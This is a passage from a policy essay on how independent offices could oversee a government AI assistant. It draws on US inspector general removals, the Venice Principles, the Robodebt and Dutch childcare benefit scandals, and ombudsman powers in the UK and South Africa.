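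Even so, the White House could stop the council's money, because agencies can spend their funds only after the White House budget office releases them. On 26 September 2025 the budget office told the council that it would release nothing for the coming year. MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council* quotes a spokesperson as saying that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public". Within days, Republican senators Collins and Grassley (2025) wrote to ask for an explanation and a prompt reversal. In November the budget office released nearly $4.3 million, enough to last until 30 January 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). CREW (2025), a watchdog group, published a complaint that accused the budget office of trying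 to shut the council down.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities said that the cut had closed portals for whistleblowers. An office overseeing an AI assistant would face the same risk if its complaints page or test results depended on a shared service that someone else could shut down.

In the summer of 2026, a House committee approved a bill to abolish the council and give its work to the budget office. *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that supporters cited a Government Accountability Office finding that the council often missed requirements when investigating inspectors general for misconduct. American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) objects that the budget office lacks the expertise and would expose inspectors general to interference. As of late September, the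 full House had not scheduled a vote, and the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

The objection is stronger for America.gov. If the bill passed, the budget office would direct the assistant's expansion to other agencies while setting standards for the people who audit the assistant.

### Removal power after *Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the case that Reyes was waiting for. It held by 6 to 3 that Congress cannot limit the president to dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition regulator, "for cause", and it overruled a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court read the Constitution as giving executive power to the president alone, who must therefore be able to dismiss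 anyone who exercises it on his behalf. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the removal protections of the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's distinct history.

*Slaughter* does not clearly strike down the notice rule for inspectors general, which lets the president dismiss them for any reason as long as he gives it in writing. Inspectors general also do not issue regulations or judge cases, two of the powers the Court relied on. But they do issue subpoenas, and some of their investigators can make arrests.

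The ruling makes a stronger law much less likely to survive a court challenge. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House passed a bill in 2020 that would have allowed the removal of inspectors general only on certain grounds. A court would now probably reject that limit, at least for inspectors general the president appoints.

The Court did not say whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint. The answer may affect the half of the 70 inspectors general appointed by agency heads, as well as the National Taxpayer Advocate, whom the Treasury Secretary appoints. A case about two immigration judges could help to settle the question. A federal appeals court was due to take up the case in the autumn of 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

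Ordinary staff have fared better so far. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled against dismissals that the administration had based directly on the president's constitutional powers (Wagner 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). If that view holds, a president could replace the head of an oversight office at will but would still have to follow civil service law to dismiss its auditors.

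The eight inspectors general are still pursuing their claim. In July, after *Slaughter*, Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide the case without a trial.

### The case for presidential control

Defenders of these dismissals argue that voters can hold a president responsible for how the government behaves only if he controls the people who run it. On this view, an inspector general who can issue subpoenas, serves indefinitely and cannot be dismissed would hold considerable power without answering to anyone the voters chose. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomed the ruling as confirming that any president may remove people who exercise executive authority.

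They can also point to precedent. President Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general on the day he took office in 1981 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). And they say some watchdogs have taken sides. The White House called those it dismissed "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" (Government Executive, 2025). Eric Soskin, who lost his post as inspector general of the Department of Transportation in the same dismissals, filed a brief supporting the government.

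Overseers need oversight too, and criticism of the council's misconduct inquiries suggests that their peers have not always provided it well. This supports giving a president the power to dismiss an inspector general, but it does not explain why the president should not have to wait 30 days and give reasons. If an inspector general really had been partisan, a written account of the evidence would have helped the president's case.

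The argument is also weaker when the White House is involved in the project under review. If an inspector general looked into why America.gov stopped answering questions about the 2020 election, the president, who alone can dismiss the inspector general, would have a personal interest in the investigation.

### The Venice Principles and a parliamentary appointment

European guidance on ombudsmen is meant to guard against a government removing an ombudsman who criticizes it. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, adopted 25 principles on ombudsmen in March 2019. They are not binding, but they are the closest thing to an international standard for these offices.

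Under the Venice Principles, parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman by a qualified majority, after a public call for candidates. The ombudsman should serve a longer term than the appointing body, preferably a single term of at least seven years. Parliament should be able to remove the ombudsman only on narrow grounds, such as incapacity or misconduct, and by a majority at least as large as the one required for election. A government should not cut the office's budget during the year unless other state institutions take the same cut. The ombudsman should have an enforceable right to see documents and databases.

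The qualified majority matters most where the government controls parliament. Under a simple majority rule, a prime minister with a one-seat majority could choose the ombudsman almost as freely as a president chooses an inspector general. If the law requires two-thirds, the government usually has to find a candidate whom part of the opposition can accept.

The European Parliament elected Teresa Anjinho as European Ombudsman in December 2024, after its petitions committee had questioned the candidates in public. She had been a member of Portugal's parliament and later a deputy ombudsman there. The procedure is open, but it falls short of the Venice Principles because a majority of the votes cast is enough to win, the term is no longer than Parliament's own, and it is renewable. Her predecessor, Emily O'Reilly, was re-elected twice.

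An ombudsman who wants another term therefore has a reason to please members of Parliament. The harm is limited because most of her important disputes are with the European Commission, which has no vote on her reappointment. This incentive would matter more if Parliament offered the public its own AI assistant and she had to investigate it.

### What each placement could offer

An office that oversees a government assistant can act sooner if it sits inside the agency. The assistant's operator can change its instructions in an afternoon, and an embedded advocate could read the change before release and ask how it would affect people like the widow. The advocate could also take up the cases of people the assistant had already misled. But the agency would have many quiet ways to discourage her, and the public might never learn which objections she had dropped.

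An inspector general could demand the instructions, the contract and any conversation records without the permission of the assistant's managers, and could quickly report a serious fault to Congress. This is probably the best of the four positions for a thorough audit, as long as the president tolerates it. It is a poor position for configuring the assistant, because the law bars inspectors general from running programmes, and it leaves the widow with nobody to argue her case.

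An ombudsman appointed in line with the Venice Principles could publish an embarrassing finding about a minister's favourite project without losing the job. A public auditor would be about as well protected from dismissal and could examine an AI assistant across every department it draws on, which an inspector general usually cannot do. Neither the ombudsman nor the auditor would normally learn of a change to the assistant until it had affected people.

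The law could narrow that gap by requiring the operator to send an outside office every change to the assistant's instructions on the day it takes effect, and by letting the office post staff in the agency. The office would then still have copies on its own computers if the agency cut off its access, as happened to the inspectors general in January 2025. Officials could still make the important choices in conversation before anyone wrote an instruction, and the outside office would hear about those choices only if its staff were present.

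## How ombudsmen performed in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Australian and Dutch ombudsmen were independent and had a legal right to see documents, but they were unable to stop two of the worst recent failures in benefits administration. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman reported on families who had lost their childcare benefit. Both injustices continued for more than two years after the ombudsmen reported.

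### How income averaging created false debts

Australian benefit recipients reported their earnings for each fortnight, and their benefits depended on those earnings. Robodebt, which the Department of Human Services began as a pilot in 2015, instead used tax records covering a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The system spread the year's earnings evenly over its fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they could not, it demanded repayment of the benefit that the extra income would have ruled out.

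Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of seasonal work, A$26,000 in total, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. She reports all this correctly. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system would calculate that she was entitled to nothing and give her a debt of A$6,500, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings by A$13,000 while she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so this does not reduce the debt.

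The method gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes but fails for those in casual or seasonal jobs, who are also likely to move on and off benefits. The scheme checked income as far back as 2010–11, so a person might need payslips from a job that had ended five or six years earlier.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded in July 2023 that the department's method of averaging income was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

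### What officials told the Ombudsman

The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that using averages to work out a person's entitlement might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention the averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had intentionally misled the Social Services staff who were preparing the proposal.

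By the end of 2016 the press was reporting many complaints about the scheme, and the Ombudsman's office opened an own-motion investigation. Its staff met Social Services officials on 16 January 2017. According to the Royal Commission's findings, which the anti-corruption commission reproduces, the officials did not mention the 2014 advice.

In February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging. The department sent a document that combined the 2014 advice with new advice written after the investigation began. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. In a covering explanation, Social Services falsely told the Ombudsman that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging, that Social Services had therefore dropped its view that the law needed to change, and that the 2014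 advice was about a different proposal.

The department withheld the instructions its lawyers had received in 2014. Comparing those instructions with the scheme could have shown that the lawyers' old advice applied to it. The Ombudsman's staff therefore had the warning but also a false reason to ignore it. An overseer who receives a government AI assistant's answers without its system prompt would have a similar problem, because the answers alone do not show what the operator told the assistant to do.

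The Royal Commission also found that the head of Human Services had told staff in January 2017 to stop responding to a request for legal advice, so that the Ombudsman would not learn that the scheme was unlawful. The anti-corruption commission later concluded that she had not acted corruptly.

### The legal question the Ombudsman did not press

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report recommended improvements to how Human Services ran the system, including clearer letters, more help for people looking for evidence of old earnings, and an evaluation before the department expanded the scheme. These changes were useful, but they could not make the debts lawful.

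The Ombudsman's office did not establish whether averaging was legal, but its report appeared to clear the system. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary, the report concluded that the system was "operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements". Human Services had paused the system in January to make improvements and restarted it after the report.

Roughly 80% of the reviews, and most of the harm, came after the Ombudsman began looking into the scheme. Human Services carried out about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 under two later versions of the scheme, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The government did not stop relying solely on averages until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the process broke the law.

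In the office's defence, senior officials deceived it about the most important document. An ombudsman normally depends on agencies to explain their files honestly, and investigations would take far longer if staff had to assume every covering letter was false. The office also had no power to give a binding ruling on the law.

The Royal Commission, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, said that neither department had satisfactorily answered an open question about legality. It said the Ombudsman should therefore have seriously considered taking advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, or at least have formally recommended that Human Services get outside advice. This seems right, because although the deception explains why the Ombudsman's office believed the departments, the office had two conflicting pieces of advice, and the second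 had appeared only after it started asking questions.

The staff could also have taken a hundred files with payslips and, without needing lawyers, compared people's actual earnings in each fortnight with the system's averages. This would have shown how often the system counted income in fortnights when people had not earned it, though it would not have settled the legal question.

### Nine years to a finding of corruption

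The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023. In April 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided to take no action. After complaints, the official who oversees it found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that all six people should be investigated.

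The commission held private hearings on 35 days and heard from the six and 33 other witnesses. In March 2026 it reported that Withnell and Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. It concluded that the other four had not acted corruptly. They included the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was the social services minister in early 2015.

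The commission referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors. It had reached its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The commission did not have enough admissible evidence to meet that standard because a court could not use key admissions made during the investigation. Inquiries often face this problem because people may say more when prosecutors cannot use their words, but a prosecution must then rely on other evidence.

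An official deciding in 2017 whether to mislead an ombudsman would have thought punishment unlikely. Dishonestly influencing a public official could already carry up to five years in prison, but there was no way to discover the deception while the investigation was still open.

### How a small mistake cost Dutch parents a year's benefit

Dutch childcare benefit helps parents pay for care while they work or study. A branch of the tax authority pays it in advance and makes a final decision the following year. Parents must be able to show how many hours of care they used, what it cost, and that they paid every invoice in full.

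The benefits office applied the last condition on an "all or nothing" basis. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, and the benefit covers €8,000. The parents should pay the other €2,000 but pay only €1,900, perhaps because they overlooked an invoice. A proportionate rule would reduce their benefit slightly, but under the all-or-nothing rule they could have to repay the whole €8,000, which is about €333 a month under the standard two-year repayment plan.

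A parent who could not afford this could ask for lower instalments, after which the office would stop pursuing most of the remaining debt. Parents did not qualify if the office decided that the debt was due to intent or gross negligence, so the rule about invoices had much harsher consequences once an official suspected fraud.

Software helped the office choose whom to check by giving each application a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, noted in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that nationality was part of some risk profiles. The data protection authority investigated and found the practice discriminatory. A risk score did not create a debt by itself, but two families missing the same receipt could have very different experiences if the office checked only one of them.

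The office also investigated people in groups. Under what officials called the "80/20" approach, it accepted the risk of penalising honest parents along with those it suspected of fraud.

### The 232 families

In February 2016 a lawyer complained to the Dutch National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, that the benefits office was taking too long over her clients' objections. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play"), a report by three of his investigators (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), reconstructed what had happened. The families in the report had come under suspicion because they all used the same childminding agency.

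A special fraud team had passed on signs of possible abuse. In November 2013 inspectors visited 20 childminders and found gaps in many of their records. They advised the office to ask each parent to bring in documents. An inspection of the agency's books in May 2014 raised more doubts but did not establish that any particular family had claimed wrongly. On 9 July 2014 officials entered an instruction to stop benefits for all 232 families from 1 September.

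Under the law, the office was supposed to ask for evidence, send a reminder, suspend payments if it had a concrete reason for suspicion, and end the benefit only once it had established that the parents were not entitled to it. Instead, it ended the benefit first and then asked for evidence. Officials told the Ombudsman that they had wanted to prevent parents from fabricating documents. He did not accept this, because someone can forge a document at any stage.

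Many parents took everything on the list to a tax office. One employee noted that a couple's papers looked right and asked colleagues to call if anything was missing. The couple still received a refusal, and the standard refusal letters did not list the missing documents. The office gave none of the parents a second chance to supply them.

The computer system made matters worse by rejecting new applications that started on 1 September, because it had recorded that date as the end of the old entitlement. According to the office, an application starting on 2 September would have gone through, but it deliberately did not tell parents this, and staff had instructions to promise nothing.

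Many parents could not pay for childcare from September because the office had stopped their benefit. The office then penalised them for not having paid for the whole year by also reclaiming the benefit they had received from January to August. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, ruled against reclaiming those months in one family's case in March 2017.

The parents filed 390 objections. By November 2016 the office had decided 344 of them and upheld 51% of those. It had missed the legal deadline for 160 of the 390, by 18 months on average. Many parents won their objections too late to restore the benefit from September 2014 onwards.

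Van Zutphen found that the office had been disproportionately harsh on the families. He made four recommendations: follow the statutory steps, tell people exactly which evidence is missing, apologise and offer the parents some compensation, and review rejected cases within three months in light of the court's ruling. He also noted that in 2015 the office had kept 3,745 families waiting three to six months for another benefit, and he called the similarity worrying.

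### The government accepts the report

The head of the tax authority replied in November, on the state secretary's behalf, in the Belastingdienst's *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"* (2017). The reply was polite and, on its face, quite positive. He agreed that the office had paid too little attention to the parents' side, and explained that political pressure to fight fraud had been intense. He said that in July 2016, over a year before the Ombudsman reported, the office had stopped ending benefits while an investigation was under way. He added that it would apologise to individual parents where appropriate, and that anyone who had suffered a loss could apply for damages.

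He also wrote that when the office looked again, it found about half of the parents were still not entitled to the benefit. If this is right, the original suspicion had some basis. But the office made that judgement under its own strict rules, and the finding does not justify stopping all the parents' payments before checking which of them were entitled.

Three months later the Dutch tax authority reported some results in *Reactie op uw vragen* (Belastingdienst, 2018). The benefits office had reviewed 55 closed files and changed its decision in five. It had received three claims for damages and refused them all. Of 221 parents who had lost their benefit for 2014, 166 had objected, and 108 of those had won back at least part of it through objections and appeals. Parents who challenged their decisions this way did far better than those who relied on the review the Ombudsman had recommended,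 although the two groups' cases may have differed.

Van Zutphen wrote again in April 2018 to ask about the apologies and the outstanding objections. The Children's Ombudsman, Margrite Kalverboer, took up the case that summer after a lawyer for some of the parents approached her. Her letter, in Kinderombudsman (2018), quotes a child whose mother could no longer go to work and was always angry and crying. Kalverboer asked how the tax authority had weighed the children's interests, and it answered that these were not among the legal criteria for the benefit. Nextens reported that after a later Council of State ruling, Van Zutphen again asked the state secretary to find a solution for the families.

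The Tweede Kamer inquiry later found that officials had treated the problems in the 2017 report as isolated and already resolved. They could do this because the report covered only one childminding agency, and the office had already changed the procedure the report criticised. The all-or-nothing rule still applied to everybody else.

### What the parliamentary inquiries found

In November 2019 an advisory committee concluded that the tax authority had been institutionally biased in this case, and the government decided to compensate the families. By March 2020 further reports had shown that the problems extended well beyond those families.

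The Dutch parliament's 2020 inquiry found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the benefits office for treating people as a group rather than as individuals, and the government and parliament for passing a law with no provision for hardship. It also blamed the administrative courts, which upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 even though the law had not strictly required it. The inquiry found that ministries had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete or incorrect information.

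A second inquiry examined why this had been possible. Its February 2024 report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), concluded that all three branches of the state had failed. A year later Stultiens, a member of parliament, said its main message was that another such scandal could happen tomorrow. He told the chamber that officials had ignored warnings from the National Ombudsman and others, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*.

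Van Zutphen testified under oath in October 2023 that he can see any document except state secrets, enter any premises and question people under oath, but rarely needs these powers because agencies cooperate (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). His difficulty, he said, is that ministers praise his reports and accept the conclusions, then disregard the recommendations. He had offered to discuss the 2017 report with parliament's finance committee and heard nothing back. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, once asked him how he could have missed it.

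He also described limits on the job. He can examine how an agency treated someone but cannot decide whether they were entitled to the money, because the courts deal with appeals against decisions. He is also not really supposed to involve himself in legislation and policy, which may be why the 2017 report described the rule on full payment without challenging it. The report also let the tax authority set the amount of compensation, which made the recommendation easy to accept and cheap to carry out.

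The Dutch ombudsman's recommendations do sometimes work. Van Zutphen's predecessor reported on fines for benefit claimants who had made honest mistakes, and in 2017 the government abolished the minimum fine and allowed more warnings, as the report had recommended. The government rejected a proposal to stop excluding people with fraud debts from debt counselling, but adopted it years later. When parliament's inquiry asked Van Zutphen about the report, he said that an ombudsman needs stamina. That is probably true, but it doesn't much help a parent who has to repay €333 a month in the meantime.

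### Which reforms would have helped

The Australian office failed to establish that the scheme was unlawful. The Dutch office identified the injustice but could not make the government put it right. The table suggests that a reform aimed at one of these problems may do little for the other, though its judgements are necessarily speculative.

| Reform | Robodebt in 2017 | The Dutch families in 2017 |
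|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on officials to assist the ombudsman | Might have deterred the deception | Little effect: the Ombudsman had the facts |
| Outside legal advice for the ombudsman | Probably the most useful change | Little effect: a court had already ruled on the procedure |
| Technical audit of the system | Would have exposed the false averages | Could have found the block on new applications |
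| Power to order a remedy | Little effect: the office did not know the scheme was unlawful | Would have helped these families, but not others under the same rule |
| Guaranteed parliamentary hearing | Uncertain: officials might have repeated the false account | Could have forced ministers to answer for the lack of compensation |

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) focused on the deception. It recommended a statutory duty on agency heads to ensure that their staff use "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman, and a matching duty on the staff themselves. It also recommended giving the Ombudsman an extra information power like one the Auditor-General has. Under its recommendations, each agency's legal division would oversee the agency's responses to own-motion investigations, and the Ombudsman would log all communications with the agency.

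The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act 1982* show that the office accepted the duty and the extra power and wanted the government to write them into the Ombudsman Act. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle, and promised legislation on the Ombudsman's powers and officials' duties. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman had since been implemented, so it made none of its own.

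A duty to assist is worth having, mainly because it makes the head of the department responsible for an incomplete answer. A junior official who finds an awkward document can then cite the duty if a superior wants to leave it out. But misleading the Ombudsman was already illegal, so the new duty may not deter a determined official much more. The log should help more with proof, because it would record what each official said at a meeting.

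None of this ensures that an ombudsman will seek independent legal advice when an agency's explanation is weak. That depends on the office's budget and habits. The office could adopt a rule that, when an automated system affects thousands of people and its legality is in doubt, it should not publish a report on the system's letters and service until an outside lawyer has seen the instructions behind the agency's legal advice. If it cannot wait, it should say prominently that it has not decided whether the system is lawful. The same caution would apply to a government AI assistant, since people could easily mistake an ombudsman's approval of its tone and layout for approval of its answers.

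The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical aspects. Such an audit would have suited Robodebt because its central error was a single arithmetic division that anyone could check against payslips. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has since helped produce a guide to automated decisions and, in 2025, reported on cancelled payments.

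The Dutch failure calls instead for follow-up. Van Zutphen's office now returns to some subjects to check what the agency has done, which makes it harder for a ministry to accept a recommendation and then not act on it. When he gave evidence, he did not ask for binding powers, and said he wanted parliament to take him seriously rather than do as he says. He was more worried that outsourcing was shrinking his remit, because people often cannot bring him a complaint when a private body carries out a public task. A law that sets up a government AI assistant could avoid that gap by stating that the ombudsman's remit covers the assistant even when a supplier runs it.

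Parliament could also have done more with the powers it already had. The ombudsman told the inquiry that members often invite him to discuss a report and then cancel because too few of them are interested. A standing rule could require the responsible minister to appear before a committee within six months of any ombudsman's report that finds serious harm to a group. For the 232 families, the hearing would have been due by February 2018, the same month the tax authority disclosed that it had changed five files out of 55 and refused every claim for damages.

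## Recommendations, binding orders and temporary stops

The Dutch National Ombudsman could only make recommendations, and the tax authority accepted his 2017 report but did little for the families it covered. Some overseers can do more than recommend. The table lists five powers, with an example of an office that holds each.

| Power | Office that has it | What the agency can do about it |
|---|---|---|
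| Recommendation | European Ombudsman | Refuse, and put up with public criticism |
| Comply or explain | UK Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | Refuse, if it gives good reasons |
| Temporary stop | US National Taxpayer Advocate, in one taxpayer's case | Appeal within the IRS, but do nothing to prejudice the taxpayer meanwhile |
| Binding order | UK Pensions Ombudsman | Appeal to the High Court on a point of law |
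| Referral for prosecution | South Africa's Public Protector | Nothing directly, since prosecutors decide whether to act |

The Advocate's power to stop the agency normally covers one taxpayer at a time. Northern Ireland's former Complaints Commissioner, an ombudsman for health and local government, had a broader power. If he found persistent or systemic maladministration, he could ask the Attorney General to seek a High Court injunction. European data protection regulators can act faster. In 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. But that power exists to protect personal data, so it would probably not cover an assistant that handled data properly but gave wrong answers about benefits.

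### *Bradley* and the duty to give reasons

The leading English case on rejecting an ombudsman's findings concerned government leaflets about company pensions. Between 1996 and 2004 the British government encouraged people to stay in company pension schemes without warning them that their pensions were at risk if the scheme wound up, according to Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*. In March 2006 the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, found the leaflets misleading. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) replied that people should have looked for details of their own scheme instead of relying on "brief, general and introductory material". An agency could easily use the same defence if its chatbot misled people.

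The Court of Appeal decided in 2008 that an ombudsman's findings do not bind a minister. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases* explains that the court rejected the ombudsman's argument that a minister must treat them as correct until a court quashes them. Parliament created the office to help it hold ministers to account, so a minister must be free to tell Parliament why he disagrees. But he needs "cogent reasons" to reject a finding, and preferring his own view is not enough, even if that view is reasonable. The court held that the minister had no cogent reasons for rejecting a finding about one leaflet, and that the rejection was irrational.

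A year later, the High Court said in *Equitable Members Action Group v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009) that this test applies directly only to findings. Recommendations get weaker protection. Sumption noted in *In the matter of an application by JR55 for Judicial Review* (2016) that in practice the government follows them unless it has good reasons not to. A minister can therefore accept that a department behaved badly and still decline to pay compensation.

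The UK's Department for Work and Pensions refused to follow an ombudsman's recommendation on compensation over the state pension age for women, which a 1995 law raised from 60. The ombudsman found that the department should have started writing to the women affected 28 months earlier than it did. The office suggested £1,000 to £2,950 for each of six sample complainants and recommended a remedy for others who had suffered injustice. According to the UK Government's *Government's new decision* (2026), campaigners brought a legal challenge after ministers refused in December 2024. During the case, a 2007 research report came to light, which officials had left out of their advice to ministers. The government agreed to reconsider and, according to the campaign group WASPI, to pay more than half of the group's legal costs. In January 2026 it again refused to pay compensation.

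The government mainly argued that an earlier letter would have made no difference to most of the women. The 2007 report found that 59% of women in their fifties, and 30% of people in their forties, had read at least part of an unsolicited pension forecast. The government took the midpoint, about 45%, as a rough guide. A large minority might still have read a letter and planned differently. But nobody can now reliably identify those women, and Which?'s *Waspi ruling* reports that paying everyone a flat rate would cost an estimated £10.5 billion.

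The duty to give reasons brought out missing evidence and forced a fresh decision, but the women got no money. *Bindmans Leads New Judicial Review On WASPI Claim* (Croucher, 2026) reported a second challenge in May. In October a minister referred an MP back to the January decision (UK Parliament, *State Retirement Pensions*, 2026). The new case was still going on eight years after the ombudsman began investigating, and DWP expected to spend about £120,000 plus VAT on it (UK Parliament, *Women against State Pension Inequality*, 2026).

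### Binding action in South Africa

South Africa's constitution lets the Public Protector, its national ombudsman, investigate improper conduct in government and "take appropriate remedial action". In 2014 the Public Protector found that the state had paid for non-security improvements to President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla, including a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure and a chicken run. She told him to repay a reasonable share of the cost and reprimand the ministers responsible. He did neither. His police minister investigated and decided that the improvements were security features, and the National Assembly passed a resolution to the same effect.

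The Economic Freedom Fighters, an opposition party, took the matter to the Constitutional Court. In *EFF v Speaker of the National Assembly*, Chief Justice Mogoeng (2016) held that the president had failed to uphold the constitution. The president could doubt the report and commission another investigation, but he had to comply with the remedial action unless a court released him from it.

Under the ruling, whether a remedy from the Public Protector is binding depends on her findings, the problem and the wording of the remedy. Her instructions to Zuma were binding because they told him to take specific steps. If she mediates, gives advice or suggests that somebody go to court, the agency may only have to consider properly what she has said. She can also refer a suspected crime to prosecutors, who may decide not to pursue it.

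The main difference between *Bradley* and *EFF* is who has to sue. An English minister who disagrees with an ombudsman can refuse and wait for a legal challenge, which people who have already lost money may be unable to afford. A South African official who disagrees with a binding remedy must go to court to challenge it. In a dispute about an AI assistant, the English rule would let the assistant keep giving the same answers until somebody won in court.

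Enforcing the South African rule can be slow, however. It took two years and a constitutional case to establish that Zuma had to comply, and in December 2017 the court ruled on another application connected with his delay, according to the South African Government's *Constitutional Court on judgement on Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker*.

### *JR55* and payments by private contractors

In 2016 the UK Supreme Court considered how far an ombudsman can go in recommending payments. A man in Northern Ireland had died of a heart attack in January 2009, after his family doctor's practice failed to follow up tests and a referral. His widow complained to the Complaints Commissioner. The commissioner found several failings but did not find that they had caused the death, and he recommended that the practice pay her £10,000. The doctor apologised and changed his procedures but would not pay. The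 commissioner then said he was inclined to report the refusal to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

The court held that the commissioner had no power to recommend the payment or make the report. Under the law at the time, he could not normally investigate a complaint that could be taken to court. He had accepted this one because the widow said she wanted an explanation, not money, so he could not then recommend money. Sumption's more general reason was that the doctor was a private contractor to the health service, and the law provided ways to enforce recommendations only against public bodies. The commissioner could recommend a payment by a private contractor only if he had first tried, and failed, to settle the complaint.

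Sumption added that the £10,000 seemed to have been "plucked out of the air", because the commissioner had not explained it. Kirkham and Thompson (2016) conclude that an ombudsman's reasons must be robust. This is good advice, although Sumption made the remark after deciding the case on other grounds.

*JR55* depended on a single statute, which Northern Ireland has since replaced, and Sumption warned against applying rules from one ombudsman's legislation to another's. But private suppliers provide the models behind many government assistants, so an ombudsman who wanted compensation for a misled user would be safer recommending that the department pay it rather than the supplier. She would also need to show how she reached the figure. For the 72-year-old who missed out on Pension Credit, it could be her weekly award multiplied by the number of weeks she lost.

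### The Pensions Ombudsman

Britain already has one ombudsman whose decisions bind government departments. The Pensions Ombudsman decides complaints about workplace and personal pensions, including those of public employees. When Mrs Yardley complained that the Department for Work and Pensions and the Cabinet Office had wrongly refused her an injury benefit, the Pensions Ombudsman noted that he could settle disputes of fact or law as well as complaints of maladministration.

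A determination is final unless one side appeals to the High Court on a point of law. In 2008 the Health Secretary brought such an appeal over a complaint by Alison Marshall. Briggs recorded in *Secretary of State for Health v Mrs Alison Marshall* that neither she nor the ombudsman had a lawyer at the hearing. A binding decision can leave a complainant facing a government department in court with no lawyer to defend the decision.

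Pensions also suit binding decisions unusually well, because a scheme has written rules and there is often a sum of money to calculate. It is harder to judge whether a chatbot's answer to a vague question left out too much.

### What acceptance rates leave out

EU institutions responded positively to 72% of the European Ombudsman's proposals in cases closed in 2024. They accepted 89% of proposed solutions and 78% of suggestions for improvement. The overall figure also includes formal recommendations, so they must have accepted fewer than 72% of those. The European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman* (2026) gives 82% for 2024, but this is probably the figure for the previous year's cases, since institutions have up to six months to follow up on suggestions. The acceptance rate for the National Taxpayer Advocate's 2024 report was 55%.

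Both figures leave out problems settled early, so they do not show that the European office has more influence. Of the 405 inquiries the European Ombudsman closed in 2025, 255 ended with the institution settling the matter or with at least a partial solution, and only 17 ended with a finding of maladministration.

An office can also raise its acceptance rate by asking for less. Suppose an ombudsman makes 15 recommendations that are easy to carry out and five that are hard, and the agency accepts only the easy ones. Her rate is 75%. If she drops the hard ones the following year, her rate will rise to 100% although she has achieved nothing more. She may do this without any pressure from the agency, because she prefers a small change to a failed attempt at a large one. Outsiders could detect it only by comparing her drafts with her final reports.

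An acceptance rate also doesn't measure what agencies do later. The Dutch tax authority did little with the recommendations it accepted, whereas the European Ombudsman investigated the Commission's dealings with tobacco lobbyists in 2016 and praised its progress in 2025. Tracking each recommendation for several years, including what it cost the agency and how many people benefited, would be a better measure.

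### The arguments over binding power

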